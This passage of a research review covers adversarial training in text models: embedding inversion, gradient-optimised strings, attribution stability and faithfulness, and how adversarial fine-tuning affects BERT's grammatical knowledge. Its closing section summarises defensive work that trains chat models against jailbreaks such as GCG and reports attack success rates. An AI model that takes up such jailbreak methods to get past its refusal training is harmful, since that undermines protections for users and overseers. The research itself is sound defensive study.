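Other text embeddings preserve much more. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to correct the guess repeatedly. In their best setting, they exactly recovered 92% of 32-token texts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied the method to newer commercial embeddings and exactly recovered up to 47.4% of short texts, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. Recovering a text's word order from its embedding therefore doesn't require CLIP-style adversarial training.

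There is also little reason to expect LEAF to make encoders more sensitive to word order, because its training edits corrupt individual words without rearranging them. An encoder can resist typos and still barely distinguish "a horse eating grass" from "grass eating a horse". The higher BLEU scores could come largely from recovering more of the right words, some of which end up next to each other.

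### Text optimised against language models

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for strings that two generative language models would translate back into a given sentence. The search starts with the sentence's words shuffled and mixed with exclamation marks, then uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. The resulting strings contain fragments of code, foreign words and punctuation, and Duan and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to people.

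Other models could nevertheless use these strings. When the strings replaced short passages about invented subjects, five models not used in the search answered 80% of questions correctly on average, compared with 98% for the original passages and 54% for the shuffled starting text. On simple arithmetic problems, the averages were 54% with the strings, 88% with the original text and 27% with the shuffled text. The strings are somewhat like model metamers, because models extract roughly the same meaning from two inputs that look very different to a person. But these strings transferred well, perhaps because the search used two models at once, whereas the metamers of standard speech networks often failed on other networks.

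All of these were standard models. No published study seems to compare how readable people find text optimised against adversarially trained generative models with text optimised against standard ones, so whether adversarial training makes such text more readable is an open question. The nonsensical openings that Gabrielli and colleagues collected come closest, but people did not judge them.

### Sentences on which models disagree

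People have judged synthesised sentences in a different kind of experiment. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, created sentences that two language models disagree about, then asked readers which model was right. Starting from a natural sentence $n$ of eight words, they looked for a sentence $s$ that solves

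$$\min_s \log p(s \mid m_1) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \log p(s \mid m_2) \ge \log p(n \mid m_2)$$

The new sentence should be as improbable as possible under model $m_1$ but at least as probable as the original under $m_2$. The search replaces one word at a time and checks the probabilities of the resulting sentences, so it doesn't depend on gradients between words. In one case, it turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys". The new sentence was much less probable than the original under GPT-2, but no less probable under ELECTRA, another language model.

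Golan and colleagues compared nine models, from tables of word-pair frequencies to GPT-2. They asked 100 native English speakers which sentence in a pair they would be more likely to encounter. With randomly chosen natural sentences, the models predicted people's choices about equally well, and even the word-pair table did quite well. With synthesised pairs, the models differed clearly. GPT-2 agreed with people most often, and the weakest models did worse than chance.

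When readers chose between a natural sentence and a synthesised one that a model rated at least as probable, they usually preferred the natural one. This happened with all nine models, even GPT-2.

None of the nine models had adversarial training. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) had earlier used the same approach on images, starting the search from noise, and found that people tended to side with robust classifiers. Most pairs of ordinary digit classifiers produced images that meant nothing to people, but the images showed traces of digits when one classifier had been trained against perturbations of limited Euclidean size. Classifiers that model what each digit looks like predicted people's answers even better than the robust ones did. Language models already learn which texts are probable, yet readers rejected their sentences, which suggests that this kind of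 training isn't enough by itself to match human judgments.

The same method could compare a standard language model with an adversarially trained version of it by having readers judge sentences that one version accepts and the other rejects. Such a study should use newer models, since *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports near-perfect scores on most tests that pair a grammatical sentence with a slightly altered, ungrammatical one. But those tests don't search for a model's mistakes, so high scores don't show how the model would handle synthesised sentences.

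Comparing models with each other also can't reveal mistakes that both models make, and two versions of the same language model would probably share many. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the sentences that models select from web documents with those that readers had highlighted. In more capable models, agreement with readers levelled off at about the level of agreement between two readers, while agreement between models rose to 4.4 times that level.

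## Word attributions in adversarially trained text classifiers

Several studies have compared word attributions, which give each word one score, in standard and adversarially trained classifiers. Most tested whether the scores stay similar after small edits to the text, or whether they describe the classifier correctly. Few tested what matters for human alignment, which is whether a person would give the high-scoring words as reasons.

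### Two ways to score words

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, such as a row of padding tokens, to the text $x$. Each entry $i$ of the word vectors gets the score

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the classifier's output for one class. A word's score is the sum over the entries of its vector. The scores of all the words add up to the difference between the outputs for the text and for the baseline.

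The line from the baseline to the input passes through points that match no word, so the attributions partly depend on how the classifier behaves at those points. The two toy models of film reviews, $x^2 + 2y - y^2$ and $3x - 2$, give matching scores on every review. But with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives "fine" an attribution of 1 in the first model and 3 in the second.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) deletes random sets of words from the text, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words remain. Each word's score is its weight in the linear model. LIME doesn't use gradients, so two classifiers that give the same outputs on all the shortened texts get the same scores even if their gradients differ. The drawback is that many of the shortened texts are fragments that nobody would write.

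### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Attributions are stable if similar texts get similar scores. One measure is Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of words and checks whether the two texts rank the pair in the same order. Four words make six pairs, so if the texts agree on five and disagree on one, tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, also take the size of the edit into account:

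$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s} \frac{d\,[A(\tilde s), A(s)]}{d_s(\tilde s, s)}$$

Here $A$ gives the attributions, $d$ is the distance between two sets of attributions, and $d_s$ is the distance in meaning between the texts. The maximum is over nearby texts $\tilde s$ that the classifier puts in the same class as $s$. A high $k$ means a slight edit can change the attributions a lot. In one of their examples, replacing "press" with "hit" in "press the delete key" lowered the classifier's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the attributions before and after had a correlation of −0.05.

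Stability is easy to get in useless ways. A classifier that ignores its input has perfectly stable attributions, all of them zero.

Attributions are faithful if they correctly show what the classifier's output depends on. The usual test removes the highest-scoring words and measures how far the predicted probability falls. The average fall is the AOPC, or area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_K}{K+1}$$

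Here $\Delta_k$ is the average fall, over the test texts, in the probability of the class in question when the top $k$ words are missing. Suppose a classifier gives "A slow but surprisingly moving film" a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and the attributions rank "moving" first and "surprisingly" second. The probability is 0.50 without "moving" and 0.42 without both words, so the falls are 0.40 and 0.48. With $K = 2$, the AOPC is (0 + 0.40 + 0.48)/3, or about 0.29, where the zero is the fall for the unaltered text. If the attributions had ranked "film" first and "A" second, and the probabilities had been 0.88 without "film" and 0.87 without both, the AOPC would have been under 0.02.

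The AOPC depends on the classifier as well as on the attributions. If a classifier relies equally on twenty favourable words in a long review, removing two of them barely changes its prediction, even when the ranking is perfect. A higher AOPC after adversarial training can therefore mean that the attributions are more accurate or that the classifier now depends on fewer words.

Attributions are plausible if they match the words that people mark as reasons, which researchers call human rationales. If a reader marks "surprisingly" and "moving", and the two highest-scoring words are "moving" and "film", precision and recall are both 0.5, so the F1 score is also 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) doesn't require choosing how many top words to count. If the marked words rank first and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/4, and the area is roughly their average,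 0.75.

Plausible attributions are evidence of human-like reasons only if they are also faithful. If a classifier of film reviews relies on the director's name, a method that always highlights adjectives would look convincing but be wrong. A faithful method would highlight the name, showing that the classifier doesn't judge reviews as people do. In *DARE*, Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023) warn that in medicine, a doctor may not notice that a convincing explanation is false.

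### Training on synonym swaps

Yoo and Qi (2021) introduced a training method called A2T (Attacking to Training) in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* and measured its effect on the AOPC. They used BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), text encoders that researchers fine-tune for classification.

A2T ranks the words of a text by the size of the loss gradient at each word's vector. Unlike HotFlip's estimate, the ranking doesn't suggest replacements. A2T tries synonyms for each word in ranked order, taking them from word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. A replacement must be the same part of speech, and the new text must score as similar in meaning to the original according to a small language model. Ranking by gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure its importance.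 Attacking 1,000 film reviews took about 6,000 seconds with A2T and 17,000 with TextFooler.

Yoo and Qi trained each classifier for one pass on unaltered texts and three passes on a mixture of unaltered and adversarial texts. Before each of those three passes, they generated adversarial versions of about 20% of the training texts. They used three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and the shorter Movie Reviews, or MR) and SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate logically. On IMDB, the share of A2T attacks that fooled BERT fell from 43% to 13%. TextFooler's success rate fell less, from 85% to 66%, and it barely changed on MR or Yelp.

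They then ran LIME on 1,000 test texts from each set of reviews and removed up to ten words. The table gives the AOPC in percentage points.

| Classifier and training | IMDB | MR | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 7.78 | 33.43 | 12.78 |
| BERT, A2T | 10.74 | 34.25 | 13.18 |
| BERT, swaps proposed by a language model | 9.12 | 32.17 | 11.14 |
| BERT, back-translated texts | 6.02 | 0.39 | 11.10 |
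| RoBERTa, standard | 0.35 | 0.01 | −1.09 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 0.43 | 0.45 | −1.01 |

A2T raised the score in all six comparisons, but only the rise for BERT on IMDB was large. A2T also helped most against TextFooler in that case. Training on a similar number of harmless paraphrases, made by translating texts into German and back, lowered the score, so more training data can't explain the rise.

The classifiers in the third row were trained on word swaps proposed by a masked language model, which predicts words that fit a gap. This training made them less accurate on unaltered texts in every case and lowered BERT's AOPC on two of the three datasets. Yoo and Qi think many of the swaps change a text's meaning. BAE chooses words in the same way, and people often disagreed with the original labels of texts that BAE had altered.

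The scores near zero are suspicious. The standard RoBERTa classifier labels 87.5% of MR reviews correctly, so its answers must depend on some of the words. Removing the ten most important words from a short review should lower the classifier's confidence by more than 0.01 points. Yoo and Qi suggest that RoBERTa may be less interpretable than BERT, but BERT itself scores 0.39 on MR after training on back-translated texts, without losing accuracy. It seems more likely that LIME ranked the words badly for these classifiers, or that something went wrong in the measurement. Without the RoBERTa results, the evidence that A2T makes attributions more faithful is one clear gain and two small ones.

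### Right answers for different reasons

A classifier can label both an original text and its altered version correctly but rely on different words in each. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, give the example of a positive film review for which one classifier relies on "clever" in the original and "cinema" in the altered version. A classifier that treats "cinema" as praise is easy to fool with another review.

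Chen and Ji tested how common this is with two older kinds of network (an LSTM, which reads a text word by word, and a convolutional network) and two transformers (BERT and the later DeBERTa). They used four datasets and two word-swapping attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, for a total of 32 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For each combination, they compared integrated gradients attributions for the original and altered texts.

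Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 combinations. Kendall's tau rose in 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 6. For the two older networks, tau rose in 10 of 16 combinations, but for the transformers it rose in only 4 and fell in 9. Tau fell most for BERT on news topics, from 0.39 to 0.25. The overlap between the five highest-scoring words also fell, from 0.48 to 0.40, while accuracy under TextFooler rose from 12% to 31%.

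Part of the fall could come from the comparison itself. An attack usually has to change more words to fool a robust classifier, and texts that differ in more words should have less similar attributions. If Chen and Ji attacked each classifier separately, as their description suggests, the robust classifiers would usually have been tested on texts with more changed words.

Their remedy, FLAT (feature-level adversarial training), gives each word in the vocabulary an importance $\phi$ between 0 and 1. During training, a random mask keeps each word with probability $\phi$ and hides it otherwise, so the classifier learns to work from the words with high importance. The loss has an extra term for every word $x_i$ that the attack replaced with $x'_i$:

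$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \gamma \sum_{i:\, x_i \ne x'_i} \left|\phi_{x_i} - \phi_{x'_i}\right|$$

The prediction loss $L_{\text{pred}}$ is computed on both the original and the altered texts. If "fantastic" has an importance of 0.9 and its replacement "marvelous" has 0.5, the extra term is $0.4\gamma$, and training reduces the gap between the two values.

Tau was higher with FLAT than with standard training in all 32 combinations. FLAT also improved accuracy under attack. For an LSTM on short film reviews, this accuracy was 17.8% with the full method, 10.0% without the term that matches importance, and 8.4% when the term that spreads out the importance values was also removed. Making the importance of synonyms more consistent therefore also made this classifier harder to fool. But FLAT directly trains the classifier to give synonyms equal importance, so the rise in tau isn't a side effect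 of robustness, unlike readable gradients in image models. A classifier can also give two synonyms equal importance for a reason no reader would accept.

Ordinary adversarial training looks better when attacks target the attributions. Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard trained classifiers with A2T on three kinds of medical text, then searched for word swaps that changed the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They measured the cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the swaps. For integrated gradients, adversarial training raised the similarity from 0.06 to 0.46 on abstracts about cancer and from 0.48 to 0.49 on drug reviews, but the similarity stayed at zero on hospital discharge summaries. With three other attribution methods, it rose by 0.02 to 0.18. Training that directly penalises changes in the attributions raised the similarity further,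 to 0.65 on the abstracts and 0.86 on the drug reviews.

The earlier work that Ivankay and colleagues cite as showing the same benefit doesn't support them. In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a similar attack on an adversarially trained BERT and on standard versions of RoBERTa and DistilBERT. When the attack changed less than a tenth of the words in a news text, the rank correlation between attributions before and after the attack was 0.38 for the adversarially trained BERT, 0.73 for RoBERTa and 0.81 for DistilBERT. They didn't test a standard BERT, so the low figure could be due to BERT rather than its training. Chen and Ji compared standard and adversarially trained versions of BERT, and their standard BERT was also less stable than their other networks on most datasets.

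Adversarial training doesn't reliably make attributions stable, because the loss rewards the classifier for giving the right answer to the altered text, regardless of which words produce that answer.

### Robustness and faithfulness

Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, introduced REGEX, which trains BERT with two robustness methods and a third method that uses attributions. The first robustness method is a form of embedding-space adversarial training, which finds the small change to the word vectors that most alters the output and penalises the resulting difference. The second penalises the length of the input gradient, which is roughly what adversarial training does indirectly. The attribution method pushes the network's attention towards the words that integrated gradients ranks highest.

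Two metrics measured faithfulness, both running from 0 to 1. Comprehensiveness, much like the AOPC, is high if removing the top-scored words lowers the predicted probability. Sufficiency is high if the top-scored words alone keep the probability up. Randomly assigned word scores served as a check.

| Dataset and attributions | Sufficiency, standard → REGEX | Comprehensiveness, standard → REGEX |
|---|---|---|
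| IMDB, DeepLIFT | 0.36 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.62 |
| IMDB, integrated gradients | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
| IMDB, random | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.17 |
| Amazon reviews, DeepLIFT | 0.21 → 0.82 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| Amazon reviews, integrated gradients | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.19 |
| Amazon reviews, random | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.16 |

DeepLIFT, which scores words by comparing the network's activations with those for a reference input, improved a great deal on both datasets. On IMDB the random scores hardly moved, so the gains there come from which words the attributions pick. On the Amazon reviews, random words became almost as sufficient as the words chosen by integrated gradients. Most of the gain there must come from the classifier keeping its prediction whichever words are left, so it is weak evidence about the attributions.

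Most of the improvement came from the robustness training. On short film reviews, DeepLIFT's sufficiency was 0.42 with a standard classifier, 0.42 with only the attention training, 0.64 with only the robustness training and 0.71 with the full method. Comprehensiveness followed a similar pattern (0.25, 0.17, 0.44 and 0.52). This is the best evidence that robustness makes attributions in text more faithful, although the comparison doesn't separate adversarial training from the gradient penalty.

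REGEX also made attributions more similar between classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The average overlap between the top quarter of the words rose from 0.36 to 0.49 across six pairs of classifiers. Robustness training therefore seems to make attributions less arbitrary, though they remain far from identical between classifiers.

### Agreement with the words people mark

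None of these studies of stability and faithfulness compared attributions with a set of human rationales. The 2023 paper on REGEX comes closest. It shows two film reviews in which the highlighted words include "wonderful" and "excellent", but it leaves a human study to future work.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2021) did make the comparison in *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness for Joint Text Classification and Rationale Extraction*. Their model classifies a text and marks the words that justify its answer, which it learned to do from human rationales. They trained it on film reviews and on MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages. The adversarial training swapped names, places and numbers in the text and perturbed the word vectors.

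| Adversarial training | Film reviews, F1 | MultiRC, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 54.7 |
| Perturbed vectors only | 48.0 | 55.5 |
| Word swaps only | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Both | 50.6 | 57.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that robust models produce better rationales. The two parts together produce a gain several times the variation between training runs, which was about half a point. Neither part alone produces a gain that large, at least on the film reviews.

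The result is weaker evidence for human alignment than it looks. The model learned to mark words as a second output by imitating people, so the marked words may not be the ones its classification depends on. The word swaps also avoided everything that people had marked, so they taught the model that the unmarked words don't matter. An ordinary attack wouldn't supply this information about human reasons. The perturbed vectors carried no such information, and on their own they added 0.3 points on the film reviews. Two annotators judged some of the marked passages, but they compared versions with and without a component that matches the start and end of each passage, so their judgements aren't evidence about adversarial training.

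Plausible attributions are no sign that a classifier is robust, because researchers can also raise plausibility without adversarial training. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a loss function for training a classifier to produce attributions closer to human rationales, with little or no drop in accuracy.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested models in which one network selects part of a text and another classifies the text from that part alone. The attacks added a distracting sentence, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. Selecting text often helped, because the first network could leave the distraction out. But models trained on human rationales lost 4 to 10 points more accuracy under attack than those trained without them. In image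 classifiers, by contrast, training for aligned gradients improved robustness. Human rationales show which sentences matter in ordinary texts, but learning from them apparently doesn't teach a model to reject a misleading sentence that resembles one of those.

The phrase "adversarially trained" can also mislead. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) reports that an adversarially trained RoBERTa agrees better with human rationales for hate speech than a standard one does. The adversary is a second network that tries to guess which demographic group a post is about, and training makes the guess harder. The classifier also learns directly from the human rationales, and the posts aren't perturbed, so the improvement isn't evidence about robustness to perturbations.

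That study dates from October 2026 and uses BERT and RoBERTa, which are much smaller than current language models. A model that writes its answer also has no single class score to attribute. Each word it generates has its own attributions, and the reason for an answer may lie in text the model wrote a few sentences earlier. In Chen and Ji's experiments, ordinary adversarial training mostly made attributions more stable in the older networks and less stable in BERT and DeBERTa, so even the direction of an effect may not carry over to a new kind of model.

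## What adversarial fine-tuning does to linguistic knowledge in text models

Attributions show which words a classifier depends on, but not whether it represents how those words fit together. BERT and similar models learn a lot about grammar by predicting missing words in ordinary text, and they lose some of that knowledge when fine-tuned for a narrow task, such as sorting news by topic. Embedding-space adversarial training seems to slow this loss. Whether that makes a model more human-aligned depends on whether retaining grammatical knowledge counts as alignment, and on whether the classifier uses that knowledge.

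### Perturbing word vectors to raise accuracy

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, introduced the method for text. They compute the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to all the word vectors of a text, then add the perturbation

$$r = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

For a one-word text with gradient (3, 4) and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the perturbation would be (0.3, 0.4). The network trains on the original and perturbed vectors together. Miyato and colleagues keep the word vectors at a fixed overall scale, because otherwise the network could make the perturbation harmless by enlarging the vectors.

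They did this to reduce overfitting, not to defend against attacks. A perturbed vector matches no word, and an attacker normally can't reach the vectors anyway. The error rate on IMDB film reviews fell from 7.39% to 6.21%, whereas random perturbations lowered it only to 7.20%.

Adversarial training also changed the word vectors. "Bad" went from the third-closest word to "good" to the nineteenth. The two had presumably been close because they fit into the same sentences. When two vectors are close, a small perturbation can move one most of the way to the other, which would explain why training separated them. The change matches human judgment that the words are opposites, but the sentiment labels supplied that information, and the evidence covers only a few words.

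Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, adapted the idea to BERT and RoBERTa, using several smaller steps:

1. Start with a small random perturbation $\delta$ of the text's word vectors.
2. Compute the loss at the perturbed vectors. The same backward pass gives the gradient for the perturbation and the gradient for the network's parameters. Store the second one.
3. Move $\delta$ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss. If its total length now exceeds $\varepsilon$, shrink it back to $\varepsilon$.
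4. After $K$ rounds, update the parameters once, using the average of the stored gradients.

Ordinary adversarial training uses only the final perturbation to update the parameters. FreeLB also uses the weaker perturbations from earlier steps, with almost no extra computation.

Zhu and colleagues also aimed to improve accuracy rather than security. They note that adversarial training can lower image classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures by 10 to 15 points, but tends to improve language models. Their method, FreeLB, raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4, and RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8. On validation data, RoBERTa improved most at judging whether sentences are grammatical (from 67.6 to 71.1), but on test data that gain was only 0.2 points.

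### What BERT keeps

In *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021) investigated the cause of such gains. They fine-tuned BERT on four classification tasks, once normally and once with perturbed word vectors, using 20 gradient steps per perturbation. They then compared both versions with the original BERT.

They began with word prediction. They hid one word of a text at a time and compared the probabilities that the fine-tuned and original models gave to each candidate for the gap, using the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence:

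$$D(p,q) = \sum_w \big(p(w)-q(w)\big)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

For example, the original model might give the only two possible words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A fine-tuned model that gives them 0.8 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.08, and one that gives them 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of 0.88. On all four tasks, the adversarially trained model stayed closer to the original, even though its loss doesn't reward closeness.

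They also shuffled the words in the test texts. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) had found in *Out of Order* that classifiers built on BERT and related models often ignore word order. On five of six GLUE tasks, 75% to 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same when the words of one sentence were shuffled. On the sixth, judging grammaticality, accuracy fell to chance.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The girls saw themselves" and "The girls saw herself". The model passes if it gives the correct word a higher score than the incorrect one. This example tests anaphora agreement, the match between a pronoun and what it refers to. Another test uses a probe, a small model trained to predict a linguistic property from BERT's activations. Here the task is dependency parsing, which means identifying the word that each word grammatically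 depends on.

The table gives percentages for ordinary → adversarial fine-tuning.

| Measure | Original BERT | Wikipedia topics | Subjective or objective | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | – | 99.4 → 99.3 | 96.8 → 96.5 | 94.3 → 93.7 | 87.1 → 86.9 |
| Task accuracy, words shuffled | – | 94.6 → 94.0 | 81.2 → 72.6 | 90.2 → 88.6 | 71.3 → 68.6 |
| Anaphora, test also used for tuning | 95.3 | 95.1 → 93.5 | 73.7 → 89.4 | 65.0 → 90.7 | 69.5 → 90.0 |
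| Anaphora, separate test | 97.2 | 98.2 → 98.3 | 88.9 → 96.1 | 95.0 → 98.1 | 89.9 → 95.5 |
| Parsing, last layer | 79.3 | 74.9 → 76.4 | 72.7 → 74.8 | 69.7 → 74.0 | 66.6 → 74.2 |

The paper reports relative improvements of up to 38% for anaphora and 11% for parsing. In percentage points, the largest gains are about 26 and 8. The anaphora gain is also inflated, because Ebrahimi and colleagues measured it on the same collection of sentence pairs they used to choose the perturbation size. On the separate test, the gains are between 0.1 and 7 points. They fine-tuned each model only once, so it is hard to say how much the smaller differences would vary between runs.

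The parsing results are the most convincing. They favour adversarial training on all four tasks, and with both larger and smaller probes. The sentence-pair tests apparently reuse BERT's original word-prediction layer, so a fine-tuned model could fail them only because its activations have shifted away from those the layer was trained on. The parsing probe avoids this problem because it is newly trained.

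The shuffling results are harder to interpret. A person could probably guess that "performances stunning the gives cast" comes from a favourable review, so a model that also labels it correctly isn't clearly behaving differently from a human. And a model whose accuracy falls on shuffled text may depend on word order, or it may handle unfamiliar input badly.

In Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiments, adversarially trained classifiers kept more syntax but were slightly less accurate on all four tasks. This result doesn't support their conjecture that keeping syntax is the key to the success of adversarial training.

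### Words that dominate

Ebrahimi and colleagues think that perturbing word vectors during training protects a model's knowledge of grammar by limiting the influence of individual words. On their account, ordinary fine-tuning lets a few words dominate the model's representations. If "stunning" is enough to label a review, its influence can spread through the layers until the vectors of the other words carry little other information.

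To test this, they replaced one layer's activations with a simplified version in which every word's vector is a multiple of the same vector (or a mixture of two), and let the rest of the network run as usual. If one word already dominates, this should reduce accuracy only slightly. The adversarially trained models lost more accuracy, so their activations were harder to compress.

They also measured how strongly each word affects the representation of every other word:

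$$S_{ij} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \lVert h_i\rVert}{\partial x_j}\right\rVert$$

Here $x_j$ is the input vector of word $j$, and $h_i$ is the activation vector of word $i$ at some layer. Each tree has the most influential word as its root and keeps the strongest links. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trees for three example reviews were flat, meaning that every other word attached directly to the root, a word such as "stunning". Adversarial training produced trees two or three levels deep for the same reviews, and also increased the average depth over all texts.

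The penalty on the gradient may explain this. In this study and in FreeLB, a single Euclidean limit covers the whole text, so the penalty is the length of the gradient over all the words. Suppose four words are equally good evidence and the classifier needs a total response of 4. Relying on one word gives a gradient of length 4, while spreading the response evenly gives $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$, which halves the penalty. Training should therefore favour spreading the response across words that carry the same information.

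If that is the reason, the deeper trees are partly a direct result of penalising gradients, since the trees are built from gradients. Nobody compared the trees with the sentences' grammatical structure. Less dominance by single words also isn't obviously more human-like. A reader asked why a review is positive might well point only to "stunning". Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that richer representations could conflict with attributions that single out a few words.

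### Keeping knowledge and using it

The original BERT parses better at the last layer than every fine-tuned version. On film reviews, ordinary fine-tuning lowered parsing accuracy by 12.7 points and adversarial fine-tuning lowered it by 5.1, so adversarial training prevented about 60% of the loss. On the other tasks it prevented between 31% and 44%. Adversarial training thus preserved some of the syntax BERT already had, whereas in image classifiers it produces readable gradients that were not there before.

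Two results weakly suggest that adversarial fine-tuning can improve linguistic knowledge as well as preserve it. The model trained adversarially on Wikipedia topics parsed 1.4 points better than the original at the eighth of BERT's twelve layers. Some fine-tuned models also beat the original on island effects, which are restrictions on how questions can be formed. But ordinary fine-tuning produced one of the larger gains on island effects (76.4% to 84.4%), so that improvement doesn't require adversarial training.

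Other methods may protect syntax as well. *ROSE* (2022) reports that fine-tuning favours deeper linguistic features over shallow ones when it skips unreliable parameter updates. Ebrahimi and colleagues expect similar benefits from other methods that restrain fine-tuning. They didn't test random perturbations or a gentler form of ordinary fine-tuning as controls, so their results don't show that the perturbations have to be adversarial.

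*How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues the opposite, that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more, because adversarial examples generally lie outside the kind of text the model was pre-trained on and because training on them takes several times as many iterations. Both versions in the BERT study trained for 6,000 steps, so the second reason doesn't apply there. The first should apply even more strongly to perturbed vectors, which match no text, yet the models trained on them forgot less. A long adversarial fine-tuning run could still cause more forgetting than a short ordinary one.

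Even where linguistic knowledge survives fine-tuning, a probe shows only that the model has it, not that the model uses it. A classifier could encode a full parse of each sentence in its activations and still choose its labels by counting favourable adjectives. The probes for CLIP's text encoder had a similar weakness. To find out whether BERT uses its syntax, one could remove the directions that the parsing probe relies on and check whether the labels change. Of the results here, only the shuffling test concerns use, and it could also be explained in the other ways already given.

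### Word swaps compared with perturbed vectors

*Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of training BERT to classify film reviews. It averaged the success rates of four word-swapping attacks, so a lower score means a more robust classifier.

| Training | Attack success, short reviews | Attack success, IMDB | Accuracy, short reviews | Accuracy, IMDB |
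|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 63.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Word swaps, A2T | 56.1% | 59.5% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Word swaps, BERT-Attack | 56.1% | 52.6% | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| Back-translated texts | 56.5% | 41.6% | 85.0% | 93.4% |
| Perturbed word vectors | 60.5% | 66.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |

Training on word swaps made the classifiers harder to fool, though slightly less accurate. Perturbing vectors instead improved accuracy but gave almost no protection. Those perturbations were limited to 0.003, compared with 0.1 to 0.4 in the BERT study, so larger ones might protect better. On IMDB, training on harmless paraphrases gave the most protection against attacks.

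Altinisik and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to label parts of speech, picked the individual neurons most associated with each label, and checked whether the words that activated those neurons most strongly had that label. Over the eight labels they report, 33 of 71 words matched after standard training and 48 of 73 after training on perturbed vectors. They conclude that adversarial training produces more specialised neurons, which is roughly what the superposition account predicts.

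The detailed results are mixed. Matches for adjectives rose from 2 of 15 to 6 of 10, but those for past-tense verbs fell from 5 of 5 to none. The accuracy of a simple classifier using only the ten top-ranked neurons rose from 34.2% to 35.3%, which is not a clear gain. Altinisik and colleagues didn't run this analysis on the models trained with word swaps, so we don't know whether the neurons in those models are more specialised or less.

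The two studies suggest that robustness and linguistic knowledge do not always occur together in text models, because the kind of training that seems to preserve grammar protected least against real edits. However, no study has measured both robustness and linguistic knowledge in the same models, and training on word swaps might also preserve grammar.

### Generative language models

In generative models, perturbed word vectors became a security measure again. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, start with a harmful request $x$ and search for a perturbation of its word vectors that makes a harmful reply $\hat y$ more likely. They then train the model to prefer a refusal $y$, while a separate set of ordinary conversations $(x_u, y_u)$ keeps it useful:

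$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)\right]$$

This time the protection carried over to real text. For a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the success rate of GCG on 40 harmful requests fell from 70% to 5%. Without the perturbations, the method barely changed the success rate. Mistral 7B gained less protection against attacks written by another language model, which still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. The results may differ from those for film reviews because the model has to learn one response to one broad kind of request, rather than keep many labels stable under small edits. The accuracy benefit disappeared, and the models' scores for conversation quality fell.

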